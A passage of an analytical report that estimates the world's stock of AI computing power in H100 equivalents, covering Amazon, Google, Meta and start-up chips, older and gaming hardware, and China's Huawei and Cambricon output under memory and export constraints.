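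Better evidence was available from the chips' supply chain. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used the allocation of TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding about 300,000 for 2024 gives 1.4 million. The forecast was nearly a year old by January 2026, which was some reason to discount it, but it did not require a guess about Anthropic. Epoch AI now also estimates how much of the world's advanced wafers, memory and packaging goes into TPUs and Trainium.

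About 1.5 Trainium2 chips equal one H100, so the error of 1.1 million chips came to about 0.7 million H100e. That is under 4% of the world total, and near the middle of Epoch AI's range of 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e for all the compute smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

Amazon's own number is imprecise. The company said "over 1.4 million" five weeks after the end of the year, and did not explain whether "landed" meant delivered or running. Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10%.

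Amazon's other chips are harder to count. Estimates for Trainium1 and Inferentia, the models before Trainium2, range from 200,000 to 1 million chips in 2024. Each has about 30% of a Trainium2's speed, so together they equal only 0.04 to 0.2 million H100e. Trainium3 went on general release in December 2025, and Epoch AI left it out for lack of evidence. Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025.

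That omission grows with every quarter of 2026. Amazon said in October that its custom-chip business was running at $25 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026). Amazon's earlier figures for Trainium revenue were income from renting the chips out. If the $25 billion is also mostly rent, dividing it by a price per chip would not give a meaningful chip count, because one chip earns rent year after year.

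### Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. It had only just launched the MTIA 300, so most were probably the older 100 and 200, which have a small fraction of an H100's speed. Half a million chips at a fifth of an H100 each, which is probably generous, would come to 100,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the world total.

Meta's $987 million in spending with Broadcom points to the same scale. At $2,300 each, the price of the cheapest TPU in Epoch AI's model, this money would buy about 430,000 chips. That TPU has 7% of an H100's speed, so the chips would add about 30,000 H100e. This estimate is rough, because some of the money may have paid for other things and Meta's chips may have cost more.

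Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but has disclosed very little about them. Epoch AI counts neither Meta's chips nor Microsoft's, because both companies produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. It believes that all the designs missing from its database, including those of start-ups and Intel, make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. That estimate rests partly on the researchers' sense that they would have heard of any programme as large as Trainium, and the Trainium2 episode is a reason to treat such impressions with care.

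### Chips that leave their designer

Through 2025, Epoch AI credited every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon because neither company sold its chips. Other firms, especially Anthropic, rented many of these chips.

Google's half of the rule no longer holds. Broadcom has said that Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders for TPU v7 in late 2025 and early 2026, and Tan spoke of one gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI allows about 1,700 watts for each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment, so one gigawatt is about 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the year's TPU production. The one-gigawatt deployment was under way by September, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. An analyst who still used the rule would eventually credit Google with 1.4 million H100e that belong to Anthropic, about two and a half times what Elon Musk's xAI owned at the end of 2025.

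The order also shows how the pricing step can fail. Dividing $21 billion by 600,000 chips gives $35,000 each, almost three times the $12,000 Google pays. Either the $21 billion covers chips beyond the first gigawatt or it includes racks, networking and other equipment. Dividing the $21 billion by $12,000 would give 1.75 million chips, far more than one gigawatt can power.

Google has begun to sell TPUs as hardware too. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported in July that Google keeps most of them for itself. Some now run in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. A count can include these chips twice, first in Broadcom's revenue and again in Google's, just as it can include Nvidia's chips twice when server builders resell them. Counting them only in Broadcom's revenue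 avoids this.

The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that in late October OpenAI also said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first large cloud company besides Google to offer them. One company designs a TPU in Oracle's cloud, another owns it and a third uses it. Amazon also plans to offer Trainium to outside customers, so counts may soon need to treat its chips the same way.

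OpenAI also has its own chip, which Broadcom began shipping in the quarter to July 2026, according to CRN. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* noted that shipments of OpenAI's and Meta's custom chips were increasing. Neither source gave a number of chips. Because Google, OpenAI and Meta all pay Broadcom for their chips, each new customer makes Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue harder to estimate. If TPUs brought in 78% of that revenue in 2026 and an analyst still assumed 90%, the TPU count would be about 15% too high. The error in the world total would be smaller, because the extra TPUs would be counted in place of OpenAI's and Meta's chips.

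### What a count of Nvidia alone would miss

A count of Nvidia's chips alone would have missed about a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most of that third comes from chips designed by Google and Amazon. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, Google's TPUs amounted to 3.1 million H100e by the start of November 2025. Amazon's chips add about 1 million, and together the two make up at least a fifth of the world total. AMD and the Chinese makers account for most of the remaining gap. The usual baseline, which counts Nvidia and AMD, still leaves out close to 30% of the world total.

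Leaving out custom chips also changes which company appears to have the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and Google for about 9%, so a ranking based on Nvidia's sales would put Microsoft far ahead of Google. With TPUs included, Epoch AI found that Google held more compute than any other company at the end of that year.

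The gap left by omitting TPUs widened during 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped had about 34% as much compute as the chips Nvidia sold. A year later, dividing You's 2 million H100e by a rough 5.1 million for Nvidia's August–October quarter gives 39%. The true ratio is probably a little higher, since Nvidia's quarter ends a month later and its sales were rising.

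## Adding smaller makers, older chips and consumer hardware

A count that covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon still leaves out smaller chip companies, chips sold before the records begin, and the graphics cards in gaming PCs and workstations. Including the smaller companies and older chips would probably change the world total by a few per cent. In theory, the gaming cards could add almost half to that total, but they are poorly suited to training large models.

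### Start-ups and Intel

Cerebras, a Californian company that makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer, is the easiest small maker to count because it sold shares to the public in 2026. The prospectus, Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), gives revenue of $24.6 million in 2022, $78.7 million in 2023, $290.3 million in 2024 and $510.0 million in 2025. Nvidia's B300 costs about $17,000 per H100e. If Cerebras charged the same for its computing power:

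$904 million / $17,000 = 53,000 H100e

That is under 0.3% of the world total at the end of 2025. Halving the price would double the figure, but it would still be under 0.6%.

Groq, a start-up whose chips also specialise in fast inference, told investors that it expected $500 million of revenue in 2025. At the same price, that would be 29,000 H100e. Epoch AI knew of no concrete sales figures for SambaNova, a third start-up. *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the company's value, but that is little help in estimating its chip numbers. A blog, The CODEW's *Hardware Watch* (2026), reported that SambaNova and the server builder Supermicro were aiming for 10,000 chips. Even if each matched a Blackwell, they would add only 25,000 H100e.

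Intel's Gaudi chips could add more computing power than all three. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million, then forecast sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, worth about $3 billion. A Gaudi 3 roughly equals an H100 on paper, so the forecast came to about 1% of the world total. Intel then stopped reporting Gaudi revenue and wrote off $361 million of related inventory in mid-2025, so Epoch AI doubts that it reached the forecast. The full forecast plus 40,000 chips for 2024 gives a ceiling of about 0.3 million H100e.

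Cerebras is growing from a very low base. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reported revenue of $230.9 million for July–September 2026, after adjustments for items such as warrants that Cerebras gives its customers. Nvidia's quarterly revenue is about 500 times as large. Cerebras also had $26 billion of outstanding orders, much of it from one contract for OpenAI to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing.

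Dividing revenue by price works less well for Cerebras now, because most of its income is rent. In the third quarter, its unadjusted revenue included $141.9 million from cloud and other services and $68.9 million from hardware, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Machines that Cerebras installs in its own cloud appear in its capital spending, as Google's TPUs do in Google's. Electrical power gives a better estimate. In August, Cerebras (2026) put its data-centre capacity at more than 600 megawatts, live or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. At the 1,700 watts that Epoch AI allows for a TPU v7 and its surrounding equipment, 600 megawatts would run about 350,000 TPUs, or 0.8 million H100e. That is about 2% of the compute sold worldwide by October 2026, though Cerebras machines may deliver more or less compute per watt than TPUs.

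### The judgement that everything else is under 10%

Epoch AI's upper limit for all the designs it doesn't cover is 10%, or about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. The chips above come to less than 0.4 million, and Meta's in-house chips add perhaps 0.1 million, for a total of about 2.5%. Microsoft's Maia and the smaller Chinese designers would raise that, but 10% still looks more like a generous upper limit than an estimate.

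Epoch AI's assessment of smaller chipmakers rests partly on research into individual companies, which it calls "relatively limited and shallow in most cases". On SambaNova, the researchers say they "have not looked hard". They also believe they would have heard of any large programme, which is reasonable for a company selling chips to many customers but less so for one building chips for its own use.

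The remaining evidence comes from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of CoWoS, the TSMC process that packages HBM with the processor die. If known designs use up nearly all of both, little is left for unknown ones. But Cerebras uses neither, and Groq's newest chip keeps its working data in memory on the die rather than in HBM. Both companies could greatly increase production without showing up in this check.

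Mentions in research papers are a rough outside check on how much these chips are used. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found 242 mentions for Cerebras, 52 for SambaNova and 24 for Habana, the Intel subsidiary behind Gaudi. It calls the start-ups' numbers tiny next to Nvidia's, and notes that the chip companies' own staff often co-wrote the papers. This supports a low figure for research use, but is weak evidence about chips used only to serve customers.

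### Why peak speed understates fast-inference chips

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the hardware has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training. When serving one user at high speed, reading the weights takes longer than multiplying them, so the speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data the hardware can read from memory per second.

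Groq's latest design shows how far the two measures can diverge. According to Nvidia, which now sells it, one Groq 3 chip performs 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,200 / 1,979 = 0.61 H100e

The chip's memory bandwidth is 150 terabytes per second, about 45 times the H100's 3.35. A rack of 256 chips counts as 159 H100e but has 75 times the memory bandwidth of 159 H100s. It has only a hundredth of their memory, 128 gigabytes against 12.7 terabytes, so a large model needs several racks or ordinary GPUs alongside the rack. H100e therefore understates the rack's usefulness for generating quick replies and overstates it for training. Cerebras's chip has the same strengths and weaknesses, with 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 and 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer.

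Groq's designs are also moving into the Nvidia baseline. Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license the technology, and the resulting product entered full production in August 2026 (Wheatley, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, 2026). Nvidia's finance chief expected volume shipments to begin by the end of October (Eastmoney, *英伟达首席财务官表示：预计将在本季度晚些时候开始向早期客户大规模出货Groq 3 LPX*, 2026). From then on, the count includes these chips but can convert them wrongly. An analyst who treats every Nvidia chip as a B300 would credit $1 billion of Groq racks with 59,000 H100e, regardless of what the racks contain.

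### Chips sold before 2022 and chips that have worn out

Epoch AI's series begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other makers, so the count is too low if older chips still work. But the series also never subtracts worn-out chips, which inflates the count. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years, and which error is larger depends on where the true figure falls in that range.

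Suppose that sales double every year and reach 10 million H100e in 2025. A count that starts in 2022 would find 18.75 million at the end of 2025. If every chip stops working at the same age:

| Lifespan | Chips still working | Error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 17.5 million | 7% too high |
| 4 years | 18.75 million | none |
| 5 years | 19.4 million | 3% too low |
| 6 years | 19.7 million | 5% too low |

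The errors never add up, because a lifespan short enough to kill the chips sold in 2022 has also killed those sold earlier.

The real errors are smaller, because sales grew much faster than the model assumes. Nvidia's compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the financial year that roughly matches 2022. At $12,200 per A100, that is 0.93 million chips, or 0.3 million H100e, so if chips last three years, the count would be only about 1.5% too high. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the two years before was about $17 billion. If three-quarters of it was compute, the same conversion gives another 0.3 million H100e, which the count would leave out if chips last six years. Google's pre-2023 TPUs would add a little to that omission.

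Retirement will matter more when growth slows. If a count runs for many years and never removes retired chips, their share of the total approaches 1/g^L, where g is the yearly growth factor of sales and L is the lifespan in years. With a three-year lifespan, retired chips make up 12.5% of the count if sales double each year and about 30% if sales grow by 50% each year.

### Gaming and workstation cards

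Epoch AI leaves out consumer GPUs, mainly because close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years came from data centres. In the quarter to October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue. Gaming, workstation, car and other chips made up the remaining 7%.

Revenue is a poor guide to the computing power of gaming cards, because they are much cheaper per operation. Nvidia's RTX 4090, its top gaming card from 2022 to early 2025, performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.33 H100e, and had a list price of $1,599. That is $4,800 per H100e, compared with $17,000 per H100e for a B300. On paper, a million RTX 4090s would provide 0.33 million H100e, and a million RTX 5090s, the successor model, would provide 0.42 million.

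The advertised figures for these cards are higher and easy to misuse. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second, which would make it 1.7 H100e. That rating is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the card can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. At 8 bits and without skipping, the figure is 838 trillion.

Nvidia's gaming revenue from February 2022 to October 2025 was about $43 billion. At a shop price of $4,800 per H100e, that would correspond to roughly 9 million H100e, almost half the world total for AI chips. This conversion is crude because Nvidia receives less than the shop price, which would raise the estimate, and some of the revenue came from laptops and game consoles, which would lower it. But gaming hardware's capacity on paper is clearly in the millions of H100e, much larger than its share of revenue suggests.

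Former mining cards add less. Until September 2022, people used graphics cards to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and near the end their machines computed about 900 trillion hashes (guesses at a mining puzzle) per second. An RTX 3070, a popular mining card, computed about 60 million. If all of this mining had been done on RTX 3070s, it would have taken 15 million cards. At 0.08 H100e each, they would add up to 1.2 million H100e. This probably overstates their usefulness for AI, because many miners used older cards or special-purpose machines that are much worse at AI, and an RTX 3070 has only 8 gigabytes of memory.

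Phones and ordinary laptops can also run small models. Epoch AI considers their contribution insignificant because their processors are far less suited to AI arithmetic and AI chips already account for a sizeable share of semiconductor spending.

### What gaming cards can do

Memory is the first obstacle to using gaming cards for large training runs. Training needs about 16 bytes for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), because the standard method stores extra values alongside each one. A model with 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, therefore needs 1.1 terabytes. That would fill 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 47 RTX 4090s with 24 gigabytes each, before counting working memory.

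The chips must also exchange their results after every training step. For this model that means about 140 gigabytes:

| Connection | Speed in one direction | Time to send 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Links between H100s in a server | 450 gigabytes per second | 0.3 seconds |
| Slot that connects an RTX 4090 to its PC | 32 gigabytes per second | 4.4 seconds |
| Home internet upload at 100 megabits per second | 0.0125 gigabytes per second | 3.1 hours |

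In *Streaming DiLoCo*, published in January 2025, Google researchers cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold by letting each site train its own copy of a model for many steps before combining the changes, and by sending the changes a piece at a time. They reached similar quality on models with billions of parameters. The home connection above would still need almost two minutes per step. Each site also needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model, so a lone gaming PC cannot take part in training a large one.

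Published long-distance training runs have mostly used data-centre chips. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents and kept them busy 83% of the time. In May 2025 it followed with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Scattered machines generated the model's attempts at problems, while a separate group of chips updated the weights. Generating attempts is inference, which needs far less communication than updating the weights, and consumer cards are most useful for this work.

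A 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per weight takes up 35 gigabytes, so two RTX 4090s can run it. With about 1 terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, they can produce at most 29 tokens per second for one user, compared with 96 for an H100. That ratio of 0.30 is close to the 4090's 0.33 H100e, so H100e is a fair measure of gaming cards when a model fits in their memory. Small training runs and fine-tuning of existing models are also practical on these cards.

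Workshops in China have rebuilt RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the same model on one card. The rebuilt card's H100e score is still 0.33, so a count in H100e does not reflect the improvement. Workstation cards come with more memory from the factory. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes, more than an H100, and about half the H100's speed.

### A range for the whole group

Nobody has measured how much gaming hardware runs AI. If we guess that it is 1% to 5% of the 9 million H100e, it adds 0.1 to 0.5 million. The other ranges come from the evidence above, with Epoch AI's 10% as the upper limit for smaller makers.

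| Correction at the end of 2025 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller makers and other uncovered designs | +0.1 million H100e | +2.0 million H100e |
| Older chips and retirements | −0.3 million | +0.4 million |
| Consumer and workstation cards in AI use | +0.1 million | +0.5 million |
| Total | −0.1 million | +2.9 million |

The high end would raise the world total by about 15%, but about 70% of that increase comes from the 10% ceiling. The small makers and Meta can account for half a million H100e, so the whole correction is more likely to be under 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total. If it is higher, the most likely reasons are Microsoft's Maia and the uncounted Chinese designs.

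## Adding China's own production

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, does not publish how many Ascend chips it sells or what customers pay for them, so analysts can't estimate unit sales by dividing revenue by price, as they can for Nvidia. They can instead choose among the unit figures given by banks, research firms and officials, or find the component that most limits Huawei's production and work out how many chips the available supply allows.

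Epoch AI already includes Huawei and Cambricon in its world total of about 20 million H100e. Even if Huawei's true 2025 output were three times Epoch AI's estimate, that total would rise by only about 5%. The same error would greatly change the estimate of China's own production, which governments consider when deciding how tight export controls should be.

### Unit figures for 2024 and 2025

Huawei's main AI chips in those years were the Ascend 910B, which has one logic die, and the 910C, which has two. The 2024 estimates for the 910B mostly agree. The news site 36kr reported about 400,000 chips, SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein both estimated 450,000, and only the Financial Times was far lower, at 200,000. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 910Cs.

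The estimates for 2025 run from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to more than 800,000. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast 805,000 in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). The market research firm IDC put the figure at about 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

Converting units to H100e takes a speed for each chip, and sources disagree on those too. Published 16-bit figures for the 910B run from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, with 8-bit figures twice as high. The 910C's 16-bit figure is 780 to 800 trillion. Nobody has published an 8-bit figure for it, so Epoch AI assumes roughly double, 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. At the middle of the 8-bit ranges:

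- 910B: 680 / 1,979 = 0.34 H100e
- 910C: 1,550 / 1,979 = 0.78 H100e

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | not split | not split | 200,000 | 0.16 million at most |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 0.39 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 0.56 million |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 0.53 million |

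SemiAnalysis counts only 15% more chips than Bernstein but over 40% more compute, because more of its chips are 910Cs. Epoch AI sided with SemiAnalysis on the mix because SemiAnalysis's work is much more detailed, while the other figures appear only in press reports. Epoch AI converts 2024 output to 180,000 H100e (90% interval 130,000 to 240,000) and 2025 output to 530,000 (450,000 to 620,000). Bernstein's mix would put 2025 output below that interval, so the interval looks too narrow. The estimate depends even more on the assumption that the 910C runs 8-bit work faster than 16-bit work. Without that assumption, the 2025 figure would drop to about 300,000.

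The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is harder to explain. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain, but Chinese firms made so little high-bandwidth memory in 2025 that such a count would have been well below 200,000. The figure is more plausible if it covers chips with Chinese dies and foreign memory. Patel and colleagues think the figure is wrong, because SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), could produce more than a million Ascend dies a year with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity.

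### Dies from TSMC and SMIC

Patel and colleagues estimate that, in addition to the dies SMIC made for it, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company.

Epoch AI's unit figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which contain 1.9 million dies. If a fifth of chips fail in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 2.4 million dies. The TSMC dies alone could have covered both years of production, so the number of finished chips is weak evidence of how many dies SMIC made. Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026.

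SMIC's output depends on yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land at random on a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of those dies work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. The formula gives the following for Huawei's AI chips, on a standard 300 mm wafer:

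| Die | Area | Dies that work | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip (Kirin 9020) | 137 mm² | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | about 400 mm² | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | about 665 mm² | 18% | about 14 |

The 70% is an assumption, but the pattern explains why SMIC has had a commercial reason to use most of its advanced capacity for phone chips. It also explains why Huawei shrank its dies for the Ascend 950, its new chip for 2026, a change Epoch AI attributes to the move from TSMC's mature process to SMIC's.

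Even at these poor yields, SMIC has enough wafers. A million good 910C dies would take about 70,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, or 540,000 a year, so a million dies would use 13% of a year's capacity. They put this share in single digits, which implies a better yield. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not a constraint.

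### Foreign and Chinese memory

Memory was an obstacle, however. A 910C carries 128 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks, and until 2026 nearly all of it came from abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, before US controls on HBM took effect at the end of December 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline.

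Epoch AI estimates how much of this stock remained at the start of 2026, assuming that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that a fifth of chips fail in packaging.

- Stock: 13 million stacks × 16 gigabytes = 208 million gigabytes
- Huawei's share: 166 million gigabytes
- Used in late 2024 and 2025: (300,000 910Bs × 64 + 610,000 910Cs × 128) / 0.8 = 122 million gigabytes
- Left over: 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs

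The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to both. The leftover memory would support 150,000 chips if Huawei got 70% of the stacks and 410,000 if it got 90%.

Smuggled memory adds to this. Two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly sent HBM to China after the ban. Both publish their revenue every month, and Epoch AI treats any revenue above the usual level as smuggled HBM sold at $15 a gigabyte. On that assumption, using smuggled stacks in 910Cs in 2025 saved about 150,000 chips' worth of the older stock for 2026, which raises the estimate from 280,000 to 430,000.

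For 2026, the same method gives enough memory for 80,000 Ascend 950DT chips, a version of the 950 with HBM. That memory would be worth only about $115 million, which a few good months of ordinary business could also explain. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that this route had closed after they exposed it. But in June 2026, Wang, Xie and Patel reported in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM through partners in third countries. One way is to import half-assembled modules, which the export rules do not treat as finished AI chips, and then remove the memory for use on Chinese chips.

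China's own HBM comes mainly from CXMT, its largest maker of DRAM (the type of memory chip stacked to make HBM). Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expect about 30,000 by the end of 2026. Only about a quarter of its HBM is usable, because only 35% of the memory dies and 70% of the finished stacks work. CXMT also has little financial reason to make more. Ordinary DRAM gives over three times as many bits per wafer at a higher profit margin, and the company's share prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect Beijing to push CXMT towards HBM.

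Timing reduces the 2026 supply much further. CXMT would make 360,000 wafers in a year at 30,000 a month, but it reaches that rate only in December, and Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. If capacity rises steadily, only the roughly 100,000 wafers that CXMT starts by July count toward 2026. Epoch AI assigns Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM, adds a little from a smaller maker, XMC, and estimates 240,000 chips.

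### Huawei's output in 2026

The last addition is Huawei's Ascend 950PR, a chip that needs no HBM. It has the same dies as the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with HBM. Its memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026, and Epoch AI judges that CXMT could supply the memory for them.

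| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, non-HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stock from before 2025 and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.80 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026. Huawei's output would be below 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch's intervals. The earlier revenue-based estimate, which treated every Nvidia chip as a B300, gives about 18 million H100e for the year, which would put Huawei at about 5%.

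A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 matches the total, but the two figures may not be independent. Half of Epoch AI's chips come from a press report about Huawei's plans, and both reports may rely on the same people. Shipments in the first half of the year are better evidence. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips from January to June. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 60% more than in the first. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the fourth quarter, should help, but at the first half's rate Huawei would ship about 1.1 million chips in the year.

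If Huawei falls short, weak demand is unlikely to be the reason. The company admitted in September that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). This supports counting from the scarcest input, since the output of a firm that sells everything it can make is limited by its components.

### The forecast that left out ordinary memory

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues used the same reasoning about memory and reached a much lower number. They expected the foreign stacks to run out by the end of that year and CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate, made a year later, is five to six times as high when counted in chips and about four times as high in H100e.

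Epoch AI's 240,000 chips hold about 1 million Chinese HBM stacks, roughly half the 2 million that SemiAnalysis had forecast for CXMT's whole output. The chip count is still close to the forecast's 250,000 because a 950DT needs only four stacks, while a 910C needs eight. The higher total comes mainly from the 950PR, along with leftover and smuggled stacks.

Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei partly avoided this problem by aiming the 950PR at prefill, the first of the two stages of inference. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. In decode, the second stage, it produces the answer token by token, and memory bandwidth limits its speed. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has two and a half times the 950PR's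 bandwidth and can handle decode.

The 950PR may be more broadly useful than that division suggests. It has about half the H100's 8-bit speed and, at 1.6 terabytes per second, about half its memory bandwidth. The ratio of speed to bandwidth is therefore about the same as in the H100, which companies have used for every kind of AI work. However, the same job takes about twice as many 950PRs, which requires extra power and networking.

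A comparison that includes 750,000 of Huawei's 950PRs but no Nvidia RTX PRO 6000s slightly overstates Huawei's share. Epoch AI notes that the two have about the same 4-bit speed and the same memory bandwidth, but its sales count leaves out workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 6000.

An input count has to be redone each year because the inputs change. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses up the old HBM stock in 2026, which would remove the 910C's 430,000 chips from the 2027 count. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied that year, which would cost over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

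AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported that Huawei will launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, so an analyst who still used the 950's rating for 960 chips would count only half their compute.

### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon's shares trade in Shanghai, so its accounts are public, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate how many Siyuan 590 chips it sold. The 2025 annual report gives total sales of 117,436 units, but that includes small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres (edge chips). The calculation removes them in four steps:

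- Sales volume grew by 201.57% in 2025, so Cambricon sold 117,436 / 3.0157 = 38,943 units of all kinds in 2024.
- Production grew by 409.84% to 127,673 units, so it made 25,042 units in 2024. Epoch AI takes these to be the Siyuan 590s sold that year, which leaves 13,901 edge chips.
- Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each. Edge revenue of 3.39 million yuan in 2025 therefore means about 7,200 chips.
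- 117,436 − 7,200 = about 110,200 Siyuan 590s in 2025.

The second step is the weak point, because the production figure covers every product line and Cambricon may have made some edge chips in 2024 too. Independent estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s for that year give this step some support. The 2025 result barely depends on it. If Cambricon had sold 25,000 edge chips in 2024 instead of 13,901, the 2025 figure would fall only to about 104,000. Dividing revenue by units gives a price of about 58,800 yuan ($8,500), just under the market prices of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan the press reported in September 2025.

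IDC's figure of 116,000 for 2025 also agrees. Its figures for the first half of 2026 are less encouraging for Cambricon, which was aiming for 500,000 chips in the full year, according to Bloomberg. TechNode gives Cambricon 5% of shipments in China. The market was about 2 million cards, so Cambricon shipped around 100,000 in six months.

### Alibaba, Baidu and the makers outside the count

Epoch AI tracks no other Chinese designers. IDC does, and its 2025 figures show how much a count of Huawei and Cambricon leaves out:

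| Designer | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | In Epoch AI's count |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | yes |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | no |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | no |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | yes |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | no |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | no |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | no |
| Others | about 140,000 | no |

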